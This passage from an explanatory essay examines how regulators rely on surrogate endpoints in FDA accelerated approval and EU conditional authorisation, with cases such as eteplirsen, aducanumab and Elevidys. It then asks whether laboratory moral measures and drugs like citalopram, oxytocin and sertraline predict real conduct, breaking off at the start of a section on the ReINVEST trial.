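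The size of a drug's effect on the surrogate matters too, though the FDA has sometimes been lenient about it. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond give the example of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (ICER, 2026). Boys with Duchenne make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. People with a milder form of the disease make a shortened version, typically at 10% to 50% of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to reach at least 10% to be reasonably likely to help. In the trials, eteplirsen produced less than 1%, and patients did no better on a walking test. The FDA approved it anyway in 2016, after a sharp internal dispute.

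Sarepta, which makes eteplirsen, still has not produced the confirmatory data it owed for the drug. In November 2025 it published results for two similar drugs. The trials did not show that patients on these drugs climbed stairs better after 96 weeks than patients on placebo.

### From the HIV crisis to aducanumab

Accelerated approval began as a response to AIDS. The trial standards of the time made patients with a fatal disease wait for new drugs while researchers collected proof of benefit. In December 1992 the FDA issued rules that let a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate, provided the company later verified the benefit. Congress wrote the scheme into law in 1997, and in 2012 it told the FDA to consider how rare a disease is and whether patients have alternatives.

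The rules came the year after the final results of CAST, and the makers of encainide and flecainide had been under no such obligation.

Over time, companies used the route more for cancer, and then for rare diseases. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that it also became a way for small companies to start earning money before paying for a large trial.

The approval of aducanumab in June 2021 did more than any other to discredit the scheme. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its trials had also measured how patients fared, but an FDA advisory committee found that evidence too weak and voted against ordinary approval. The FDA then granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced plaques, and three members of the committee resigned.

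A surrogate is supposed to stand in for an outcome that nobody has measured yet. With aducanumab, researchers had already measured the outcome and the results were unconvincing, so it made little sense to fall back on the surrogate. People from industry, insurers and patient groups told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that using accelerated approval to salvage a drug in this way is one of the signs that its benefit will never be confirmed.

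The manufacturer, Biogen, priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would cover this kind of drug only on the condition that further evidence was collected from patients, which effectively overrode the FDA. Two congressional committees investigated the approval. In 2022 a government inspector reviewed 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials and found that 35 of the trials were past their original completion date.

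### What the 2022 law changed

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) at the end of 2022. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial already be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also creates a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company delays it.

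The timing of the confirmatory trial matters because few patients will risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. Another FDA draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), counts a trial as under way if it has begun to enrol patients, has a realistic completion date, and is making enough progress to meet it. If the agency expects recruitment to collapse after approval, it may want every patient enrolled beforehand. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases, and for drugs against an infection that isn't currently spreading. Companies can also run the trial in a slightly different group of patients, and for cancer drugs they often choose patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

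The faster procedure seems to work. Companies have contested the FDA's plans to withdraw an accelerated approval only three times. The agency took 11 months to withdraw bevacizumab for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new law, it took seven months to withdraw melflufen.

But the FDA doesn't have to use the powers FDORA gives it, as it showed with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that Sarepta also makes. *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026) describes the case. The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 because it made patients produce a shortened dystrophin. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In June 2024, against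 the advice of three review teams, the agency nevertheless converted the approval to an ordinary one for boys who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't. In November 2025, after two patients who couldn't walk had died of liver failure, the FDA restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk.

The FDA had some grounds for its decision in 2024. The boys on Elevidys did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up, and families said these gains mattered to them. But when a trial measures many outcomes, a few usually look good. The FDA could have left the drug on accelerated approval and asked for another trial.

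Both guidances came out as drafts, and by May 2026 the FDA had not published a final version of the main one. The agency still grants accelerated approval, as it did on 4 September 2026 for a treatment for advanced breast cancer (FDA, 2026).

### Conditional authorisation in Europe

The European Union has had a comparable scheme, conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. Like the American scheme, it is for serious diseases with an unmet need and obliges the company to supply the missing evidence later. It applies whenever the data are incomplete, whether or not the trial used a surrogate. The authorisation lapses after one year unless the authorities renew it, whereas an American accelerated approval stands until the FDA withdraws it. On paper, the European scheme therefore puts more of the burden on the company. Europe also has a procedure called accelerated assessment, but despite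 the similar name, it only shortens the review of an application.

European regulators rely on surrogates about as readily as American ones do. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* (Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 51 products that went through two European regulatory procedures between 2011 and 2018. Of these products, 94% relied on a measure with a biologically plausible link to the outcome, but only 61% of the decisions rested on a measure with reasonable evidence that it works as a surrogate.

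Two tuberculosis drugs, bedaquiline and delamanid, show how that gap arises. Their trials measured whether the bacteria disappeared from patients' sputum within two months. According to *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, this measure predicts relapse well in ordinary tuberculosis, but nobody had data on whether it does in the drug-resistant kind these drugs treat. It probably does, and the patients had few other options, so the approvals look reasonable despite the missing data.

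### The FDA's list of surrogates

In 2016 Congress ordered the FDA to publish a list of the surrogates it accepts. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists each surrogate with the disease, type of patient, type of drug and kind of approval it can support. A reduction in blood pressure can support ordinary approval for any type of drug for high blood pressure. A reduction in amyloid plaques can support accelerated approval for antibodies against Alzheimer's disease. The FDA updates the table every six months and warns companies that a surrogate it accepted for one drug may not be acceptable for another.

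The FDA also promises to leave out of the table any surrogate that supported an accelerated approval if the confirmatory trials then failed to show a benefit. Some entries seem to conflict with that promise. The table still lists birth before 37 weeks as a surrogate for drugs of Makena's type, and a rise in haemoglobin for drugs of voxelotor's type in sickle cell disease. The fault may lie with the drug rather than the surrogate, and etavopivat, which raised haemoglobin and delayed pain crises, supports this. But the table doesn't explain why an entry has stayed, so a company can't tell whether the FDA has re-examined the surrogate.

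For breast cancer, the table lists the absence of cancer at surgery, which had a trial-level *R*² of 0.03, as an acceptable basis for accelerated approval.

In 2024 Joshua Wallach's group checked how much evidence supports the markers in the table. According to Emory University, the group took 37 markers listed for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer and searched for meta-analyses that used trials to compare treatments' effects on the marker with their effects on clinical outcomes. *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic chronic disease treatments* (Wonder, 2024) reports that the group found none for 22 of the 37 markers, and that few of the analyses for the other 15 reported strong evidence.

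A marker can be sound without a meta-analysis. Lowering dangerously high potassium is worthwhile without one, and a rare disease may have too few trials to combine. Still, many of these markers can support ordinary approval, for which the FDA says it wants proof that they predict benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that agency officials used to describe a meta-analysis of trials as the usual minimum for that proof, but more recently have said they consider a range of evidence, including knowledge of the mechanism. Drug developers treat anything in the table as accepted. The Federation suggests that the FDA print the strength of the evidence beside each entry, which would take little effort and seems plainly right.

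Researchers have also been poor at telling readers when they use a surrogate. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, of which 107 had a surrogate as their main measure. Only about a third of those discussed whether it had been validated. Two sets of reporting rules are now meant to correct this. SPIRIT-Surrogate covers the plan researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-Surrogate covers the report they publish afterwards. Under both, researchers should state that the measure is a surrogate, explain why they chose it and give the evidence for it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* makes clear that researchers don't have to change a trial's design to comply. A trial can therefore follow the rules and still rest on a worthless surrogate, though readers will have a chance to notice.

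### How often were the surrogates wrong?

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half of them have become ordinary approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. The other half includes drugs that failed, drugs that companies withdrew for other reasons and drugs still awaiting results, so fewer than half have failed so far.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also report that cancer drugs now reach ordinary approval or withdrawal sooner. Those approved between 1992 and 2013 took an average of 4.3 years to reach ordinary approval, or 9.5 years to be withdrawn. For those approved between 2014 and 2024, the averages were 2.3 and 3.2 years. Part of this improvement is probably an illusion, since the later averages don't yet include slow cases, such as a drug approved in 2020 that will be withdrawn in 2029. But the FDA has certainly become more active, withdrawing six cancer approvals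 between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since.

An accelerated approval can be converted to an ordinary one without proof that the drug helps patients live longer or better. Among cancer drugs that got accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 based on progression-free survival and were later converted, a third had shown no improvement in survival or quality of life.

Trapani and colleagues cite an older, more discouraging analysis of 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA based on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, 18 of the drugs had failed to extend survival in randomised trials and the effect of 13 on survival was still unknown, which leaves five that had extended it.

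Some of the 18 may work better than that suggests. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison arm switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which shrinks any difference in survival, and some trials are too small to detect a modest gain. A drug that hasn't been shown to lengthen survival might help a little, do nothing, or kill people. None of these counts separates the three, so nobody can say how often regulators have approved a drug that kills patients, as encainide did.

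Some approved drugs fail for reasons other than a bad surrogate. Olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, got accelerated approval after a small trial in which patients who took it went 2.5 months longer before their cancer grew and lived 11.8 months longer. A larger trial found no gain in survival, and the drug came off the market in 2019. The small trial had measured survival directly, but its result was wrong.

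In a broader comparison, Ciani and colleagues found that trials with a surrogate as their main measure reported effects more than 40% larger than trials that measured a final outcome (ratio of odds ratios 1.46, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). If a final-outcome trial found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad result by 20%, a surrogate trial would report a cut of roughly 45%. The interval is wide, and the two groups of trials tested different treatments, so some of the gap may have other causes. A surrogate can still be useful when the drug changes it more than it changes the outcome, as long as doctors don't mistake one effect for the other. Patients who hear only about the effect on the surrogate will probably expect too much from the drug.

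### Ordinary approvals on surrogates

The FDA uses surrogates far beyond accelerated approval, the pathway that has drawn most of the criticism. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* reports that surrogates supported 48% of drug approvals in 1995–1997 and 60% in 2015–2017.

*Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a Canadian group's July 2026 *JAMA* analysis of all 385 approvals for adult solid cancers between 2006 and 2025. Only a little over a quarter were accelerated approvals. Most of the approvals that relied on a surrogate were ordinary ones, which don't require a confirmatory trial. The measures had also become weaker.

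| Share of cancer drug approvals based on | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate (how many patients' tumours shrank) | 10% | 42.6% |
| A trial with no comparison arm | 12.9% | 37.2% |

The researchers say that response rate predicts overall survival less well than progression-free survival does. They conclude that the FDA should use accelerated approval more often, because ordinary approval based on a surrogate doesn't require a later trial to confirm that the drug benefits patients.

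The FDA's table allows this. It lists both tumour measures as suitable for either kind of approval, depending on factors such as how large and lasting the effect is and what other treatments exist. That is a fair principle, since a drug that makes most patients' tumours disappear for years needs less confirmation than one that shrinks a few patients' tumours for a month. Also, 60% of the 385 approvals were for new uses of drugs already on sale, whose side effects doctors knew something about. But an earlier study gives reason to doubt that the FDA applies the principle strictly. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* found that in about a third of 194 approvals from 1992 to 2019, the FDA was accepting the surrogate for that type of cancer for the first time, and in those cases the surrogate's link with survival was often weak or absent.

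### Why viral load, blood pressure and LDL cholesterol have held up

Some surrogates have proved reliable. For HIV, the FDA grants ordinary approval to drugs that make the virus undetectable in the blood. For patients who have already taken many HIV drugs, it accepts a drop in viral level of more than 0.5 log10 (about two-thirds).

Viral load is a better surrogate than the CD4 count because it is closer to the cause of the disease. The virus destroys the immune system, and the CD4 count reflects some of that damage. A drug that stops the virus multiplying should prevent the harm however the virus causes it. If the virus becomes resistant, the viral load rises again, so doctors can also see when the drug has stopped working.

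High blood pressure does its damage by straining the heart and arteries, so again the marker is part of the cause. The evidence is also stronger because the trials covered so many classes of drug. If only one class had reduced strokes, the benefit might have come from something else that those drugs do. This is why the FDA accepts blood pressure as a surrogate whatever the drug's mechanism.

LDL particles carry cholesterol into artery walls, where it builds up. People who inherit very high LDL tend to have heart attacks young, and drugs that lower LDL have prevented heart attacks in large trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give LDL as their example of a validated surrogate. Yet the drug torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and raised the death rate. A drug's effect on LDL can be a good guide to the benefit it brings by lowering LDL, but it doesn't measure the drug's other effects.

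Regulators came to trust all three through many trials that counted strokes, heart attacks, AIDS cases or deaths. The evidence for HIV came fairly quickly because so many untreated patients fell ill and died. Trials in a slow disease with few patients may never produce that kind of evidence.

### How much proof should come first?

Supporters of early access can point to real successes. Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia, pembrolizumab for melanoma and several HIV drugs all reached patients through accelerated approval, and Merck estimates that pembrolizumab arrived about three years sooner as a result. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages three and a half months each, though some patients surely gained years and many gained nothing.

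Critics reply that a useless drug also harms patients, who suffer its side effects and may pass up a treatment that works. The public pays for such drugs too. Medicare spent $224 million between 2017 and 2019 on four cancer drugs for six uses in which they later failed to show a benefit.

The balance depends partly on how quickly regulators correct their mistakes. Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of working. If it works, early approval saves *B* lives a year for the *G* years by which it arrives sooner. If it doesn't, it costs *H* lives a year for the *W* years until it comes off the market. Early approval saves lives on average if

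$$p \times B \times G > (1 - p) \times H \times W$$

Suppose a good drug saves five people a year for every one that a bad drug kills, and early approval makes drugs available three years sooner. If bad drugs stay on sale for 9.5 years, the average for the older cancer withdrawals, early approval is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 39%. If they stay for 3.2 years, the threshold falls to 18%. A regulator that withdraws failed drugs quickly can therefore approve drugs that are less likely to work. But if a bad drug kills as many people a year as a good one saves, the chance of success has to be above 52% even with the quicker withdrawals.

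Those who want stricter proof also argue that early approval makes it harder to find out whether a drug works, because patients leave trials or never join them. FDORA addresses much of this by having the confirmatory trial start before approval, but it does less for patients outside the trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a safety board monitors the people in a confirmatory trial and can stop it, while everyone else who takes the drug has no such protection. Side effects also tend to appear before benefits, so doctors may prescribe a drug for years while knowing more about its harms than its benefits.

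In a study described in RAPS's *Patients favor accelerated approval for oncology drugs without alternatives*, people with breast cancer were most willing to accept weaker evidence when no other treatment existed. Their preference roughly matches the law, and it is a good reason to hold drugs to a higher standard when patients already have an effective treatment.

Stricter proof is hardest to get for rare diseases. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have Barth syndrome, an inherited disorder that weakens the heart and muscles. Elamipretide, a drug for it, failed in the randomised part of its trial but looked better when patients went on taking it and researchers compared them with past patients. The FDA refused ordinary approval, suggested that the company use the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee as a surrogate, and gave the drug accelerated approval on that basis in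 September 2025. No one could have validated knee strength across 15 or 20 trials, because a disease this rare will never have that many.

Demanding full validation here would in effect mean refusing every drug that can't be shown to improve the final outcome. But with so few patients, a confirmatory trial is also unlikely to settle whether a drug works, and FDA guidance rules out accelerated approval where such a trial isn't feasible. If the agency wants to make exceptions, it could at least set in advance the smallest effect on the surrogate it will accept, and refuse drugs that fall as far short as eteplirsen did.

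## What do trials of moral enhancers measure, and does it predict conduct?

Moral scores from economic games, hypothetical dilemmas and questionnaires are a weak guide to how people behave outside the laboratory. Hardly anyone has tested whether a drug that changes such a score also changes conduct.

### A game and a dilemma

In the *ultimatum game*, one player gets some money, say £10, and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, they both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down low ones. The first player's score is the amount offered, and the second player's is how often they reject unfair offers.

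The *dictator game* is the same as the ultimatum game, except that the second player can't refuse the offer. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had the same group of people play both games with £10. In the dictator game, 37% gave nothing. In the ultimatum game, only 3% offered nothing, so a good part of the apparent generosity there is probably an effort to avoid refusal.

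The best-known dilemmas are about a runaway trolley that is going to kill five people. In the "switch" version, you can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever but refuse to push the man (Terbeck and Francis, 2018, *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement*). Researchers typically ask how acceptable the sacrifice is and average the answers over a set of dilemmas. On a scale from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate), someone who answers 2 on six dilemmas and 4 on four others scores 2.8.

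It isn't obvious whether a high or low score is better, because a person may endorse pushing the man out of concern for the five or because hurting people doesn't bother them much. Terbeck and Francis cite evidence that people with antisocial traits are more willing to push. The wording also affects the answers. More people endorse the sacrifice when asked whom to "save" than when asked whom to "kill", and people answer "is it acceptable?" differently from "would you do it?"

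The Self-Report Altruism Scale is a questionnaire that lists 20 good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. People rate from 1 to 5 how often they have done each, so totals range from 20 to 100.

### Two drugs that seemed to change the scores

Citalopram is an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and three colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers took a single dose. Compared with placebo, citalopram made people less willing to endorse harming one person to save several, though Terbeck and Francis note that this happened only in dilemmas where the harm is up close, like the footbridge. People on citalopram also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Crockett proposed that serotonin makes harming others more unpleasant,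 whether the victim is an imaginary man on a bridge or a player who would lose money.

That is plausible, but rejecting an unfair offer in the game both punishes the person who made it and upholds a norm of fairness at one's own expense. Someone who stops rejecting such offers may have become kinder, or just more willing to accept unfair treatment.

The philosopher David DeGrazia cited the experiment as evidence that drugs like citalopram make people less inclined to assault others. Crockett objected in 2014 that nobody had shown this in healthy volunteers, and that it would be hard to test both practically and ethically. Doctors had found such drugs useful against aggression only in certain kinds of patient, and serotonin seemed to matter more for impulsive than for planned violence. She also warned about side effects, because serotonin is involved in learning, sleep, appetite, memory and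 sexual behaviour. In the earlier sum for drugs and markers, those effects belong in *e*, the part the score doesn't capture.

Crockett later studied choices about real pain in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015). Volunteers chose between sums of money and painful shocks, either for themselves or for someone else. Increasing serotonin made people more averse to causing harm, according to the review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*. This is better evidence than ratings of imaginary trolley dilemmas, because the pain was real. But the experimenters still set the options and the payments, and people who hurt others outside a laboratory are rarely paid a set amount to do it.

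The evidence on the hormone oxytocin is shakier. The first finding came from the *trust game*, in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. The amount the first player sends is the trust score. In 2005 researchers reported in *Nature* that people sent more after taking oxytocin, and some enthusiasts began calling the hormone the "moral molecule". Later experiments suggested that it makes people favour their own group. An opinion article in Scientific American, *“Moral Enhancement” Is Science Fiction, not Science Fact*, goes further, arguing that oxytocin reduces cooperation with outsiders and can even promote aggression against them.

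That claim also rests on laboratory scores, so it deserves the same caution as the original claim, which did not hold up. In 2020 a team that included one of the 2005 researchers repeated the trust experiment with several hundred people and found that oxytocin did not increase trust under the conditions of the first study. A drug has to change a score reliably before it is worth asking what the change predicts.

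### Do people with higher scores behave better?

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez ran one of the most thorough tests of whether game scores predict conduct. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions on different days of the same week. In the first session they filled in the altruism questionnaire, and in the second they played seven games for real money, including the dictator, ultimatum and trust games. In the third they did an unrelated task about consumer products and collected £30 in cash, which always included small change.

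The participants then left the laboratory one at a time, about three minutes apart, and each met a research assistant outside who made a request. Some were asked to help carry two boxes to the basement, some to lend their phone for a quick call, and others to donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with behaviour in the five situations, and with donations in the three money situations combined. Of the 48 correlations, one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022) gives the average correlation as about 0.03.

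The final version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), also pooled earlier studies comparing games with behaviour outside the laboratory. The average correlation was 0.14. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) adds that only 39.7% of the correlations were significant.

If someone's game score is in the top half, we might guess that their conduct is in the top half too. Assuming both measures follow a bell curve, that guess would be right about 54% of the time with a correlation of 0.14 and 51% of the time with a correlation of 0.03, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

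The gap between 0.14 and 0.03 may not mean much. Only 274 people had usable results from the situations outside, so the 0.03 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. Some situations could also reveal less than others. Of the 50 people asked to carry boxes, 44 agreed, which left only six refusals for any score to predict. The 0.14 may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one.

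People were fairly consistent from game to game, since about two-thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant. But their decisions in the games weren't consistent with how they responded to the person with the collecting bucket. The games matched the questionnaire little better, as only three of the eight game decisions were related to it, with no correlation above 0.2.

### Would you shock a mouse?

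Answers to dilemmas are harder to check against conduct, because researchers can't stage a fatal trolley accident. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice instead. Students first rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one by one and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually got a shock.

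Another 83 students only read about the set-up, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. Among students facing live mice, 16% did not press it.

Scores on the ten dilemmas predicted what students said they would do about the mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship), but did not significantly predict what they did (odds ratio 1.35). Students with higher scores did press the button faster, and reported less doubt and discomfort, so the dilemmas seem to have measured something about how people experience such a decision.

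The experiment is clever but easy to overinterpret, because many of the students thought the harm was about as likely to be real as not. Asked afterwards, they were on average 55% sure that no shocks would be given. Only 12 were completely sure, though, and most felt very uncomfortable, so they did take the choice seriously.

The difference between the two odds ratios is also uncertain. In their reply to critics, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets say the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they found for the hypothetical mice. But the odds ratio and test statistic in the original paper imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice. That range includes both 1, which would mean no relationship, and 2.14, the odds ratio for the hypothetical choice.

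Colman, Gold and Pulford object in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the researchers asked students only for a decision about the mice, not for a moral judgement. A person can think an act wrong and do it anyway. Colman and colleagues also report the opposite result from their own work, in which the real harm was that orphans would lose meals. If the difference between imagined and real choices changes direction with the kind of harm, a fixed adjustment cannot correct for it.

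Bostyn's group has since repeated the test with human volunteers and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or have a third person receive one instead. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict these choices, but only modestly.

The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. Many switched, some because they wanted to spread the pain fairly. Since even a choice made a few minutes earlier did not predict the next one, the failure of a questionnaire from two weeks earlier is weak evidence that the questionnaire was flawed.

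### Can better measurement raise the correlations?

Defenders of the laboratory measures can reasonably say that a single game and a single request for money are both poor samples of a person's character. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much this matters:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 \times R_2}$$

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how well each measure's scores agree from one occasion to another. If the true correlation between generosity in games and generosity in life were 0.5, and each measure had a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.15, about what the earlier studies found.

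Safra and colleagues tested part of this idea by having 275 people play 16 trust games in each of ten sessions over three weeks. People's willingness to trust varied a lot from session to session, while their answers to a trust questionnaire stayed stable. The average score across all sessions matched the questionnaire, but so did the score from the first session alone, so the repetition was less necessary than the researchers had expected. The study also compared one score with another, so it doesn't show how well either predicts conduct.

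Wang and Navarro-Martinez made the dictator game more lifelike step by step, so that the recipient was in real need, the player had earned the money, and the two met face to face. With each addition, the game became a much better predictor of whether people gave to a charity collector on campus. But the changes didn't help it predict who would look up volunteering opportunities when an email invited them to.

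This result is useful for forecasting donations to charity collectors but less encouraging for moral enhancement. The game predicted donations better because it copied the situation it was meant to predict, but a moral enhancer is supposed to improve conduct in situations nobody has copied in advance.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that answers to moral dilemmas predict conduct. Dickinson went back to 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier, and gave them new ones in which the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses. The old answers significantly predicted the new choices. The new task still had a trolley, a lever and two tracks, though, so some of the agreement may come from people solving the same puzzle the same way. Personality traits that had correlated with the hypothetical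 answers did not correlate in the same way with the choices that cost people money.

Some game scores also correlate with large differences in people's lives. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022) used a version of the dictator game in which a player may have to give up more or less than one token for the other person to gain one. They found that 284 American physicians were twice as likely to be altruistic as people in the comparison groups, who included medical students and well-paid graduates.

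Raymond Fisman and Shachar Kariv, two of the researchers on that team, had used the same kind of game in earlier work. Among Yale law students, those who preferred equal shares to a larger total were more likely to go on to work for non-profit organisations. In a broad sample of Americans, people with the same preference were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012. These results suggest that such games measure something related to consequential choices outside the laboratory.

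But the score that predicted votes and careers measured people's preference for equality over efficiency, not how much they gave away. A drug that strengthened this preference might move some voters to the left, and few people, at least on the right, would call that moral enhancement.

### What do the games measure?

In *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, the philosopher of science Jiménez-Buedo (2026) argues that the games don't measure any one thing. Different studies have called the amount given in the dictator game altruism, generosity, fairness or sensitivity to norms, often without defining the term. Jiménez-Buedo also finds that researchers haven't improved the games and the concepts behind them together, as scientists did over a long period with thermometers and temperature, using each to correct the other. The ultimatum game therefore lacks the history of the portable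 thermometer to which some have compared it. Most researchers use the games to test hypotheses about something else, such as discrimination.

One of her examples is relevant to citalopram. The Machiguenga people of Peru reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game less often than Western players do. The anthropologist who discovered this thought their limited experience of markets gave them a different idea of what the game was about. Volunteers on citalopram also rejected fewer unfair offers, but the explanation given was that they disliked causing harm. Rejection rates alone can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

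Jiménez-Buedo is probably right that the games are poor instruments for measuring a trait. A score from them could still serve as a surrogate, because it could predict a drug's effect on conduct even if nobody is sure what it measures. But without the kind of knowledge that doctors have about viral load, the only reason to trust a score for a new drug is its record in past trials, and moral enhancers have almost no such record.

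### People who differ and people on a drug

The correlations above concern differences between people. No drug had caused some volunteers to send more money or score higher on dilemmas than others. The correlations are therefore evidence of individual-level surrogacy, though the evidence is weak. Judging a moral enhancer by its effect on a score requires trial-level surrogacy.

Confounding is as much of a risk here as in medicine. People with more money may give more both in the dictator game and to charity, but a drug that raised giving in the game wouldn't make anyone richer, so it might not raise charitable giving. A drug might also make people wary of endorsing anything drastic on a rating scale without changing their behaviour. It could even make conduct worse, because someone who has become more reluctant to hurt anybody may also be slower to step in when a stranger is being attacked.

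In the citalopram experiment, the drug had stronger effects on volunteers who were already high in empathy. If people low in empathy commit most violence, such a drug could improve the average score by changing people who were unlikely to hurt anyone anyway.

The weak correlations don't prove that the drugs fail, either. Conduct also depends on habit, mood, money and who is watching, which can hide a real link between scores and conduct when researchers compare individuals. A randomised trial balances these influences between its arms, so a drug could shift both the scores and the conduct of a group even if the score poorly predicts any one member's conduct.

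The existing correlations allow a rough estimate of how large a trial might have to be to detect a change in conduct. Suppose a drug raises a game score by half a standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for blood pressure and strokes, detecting that takes about 63 people per arm. If the score correlates with conduct at 0.14, and the correlation is entirely causal, conduct improves by 0.07 of a standard deviation, which takes about 3,200 people per arm to detect. With a correlation of 0.03, it takes about 70,000. The drug's true effect on conduct would be larger than calculated here if the score is noisy, and smaller or absent if a shared cause such as wealth accounts for some or all of the correlation.

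The studies that compared scores with behaviour, by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, Bostyn's group and Dickinson, have so far been separate from the drug studies. The citalopram and oxytocin researchers gave people a drug but didn't follow them out of the laboratory to see how they treated others. Terbeck and Francis, who have run similar drug experiments, say they weren't thinking about moral enhancement at the time and wanted to learn how the brain makes moral judgements. A single dose and an afternoon of tests can be enough for that. To find out whether a drug improves conduct, researchers have to measure conduct, as they later did when they tested whether sertraline, a drug of the same class as citalopram, reduced reoffending by violent men.

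## What happened when a drug was tested against real violent offending?

The antidepressant sertraline made no difference to violent offending in the first large placebo-controlled trial that counted offences. The Australian trial, ReINVEST, involved 630 impulsive men with repeated convictions for violence. Within a year, about 22.5% of the men in each group committed a violent offence that led to a conviction. The drug had looked very promising in an earlier study with no placebo group, where men taking it improved greatly on measures of anger and impulsiveness.

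### Serotonin and impulsive violence

Sertraline, like citalopram, is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI). Researchers had found lower levels of a serotonin breakdown product in the spinal fluid of violent offenders, which suggested that too little serotonin makes people impulsive and aggressive. Other studies had linked poor impulse control to violent crime. If both links were causal, raising serotonin should make impulsive men less violent.

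This argument resembles the case for suppressing extra heartbeats, but it started from a weaker correlation. The review *Neurobiology of Aggression* cites a meta-analysis of more than 6,500 participants that found only a small, marginally significant link between serotonin and aggression, although researchers had repeatedly called the link strong.

Several small studies had also reported less anger and impulsiveness in impulsive, aggressive psychiatric patients given SSRIs, according to the trial's protocol, *Sertraline hydrochloride for reducing impulsive behaviour in male, repeat-violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Schofield and colleagues, 2021). But Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* that such studies mostly used laboratory measures or patients' own reports of their aggression. No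 placebo-controlled trial had tested whether an SSRI reduced violent reoffending.

Philosophers disagree about whether a drug like this would be a moral enhancer. The handbook chapter *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) discusses drugs for violent offenders as possible examples, but notes that some see their use as mere control of behaviour. If better conduct is enough, even without better motives, a drug that led violent men to attack fewer people would be a moral enhancer.

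### A pilot without a placebo group

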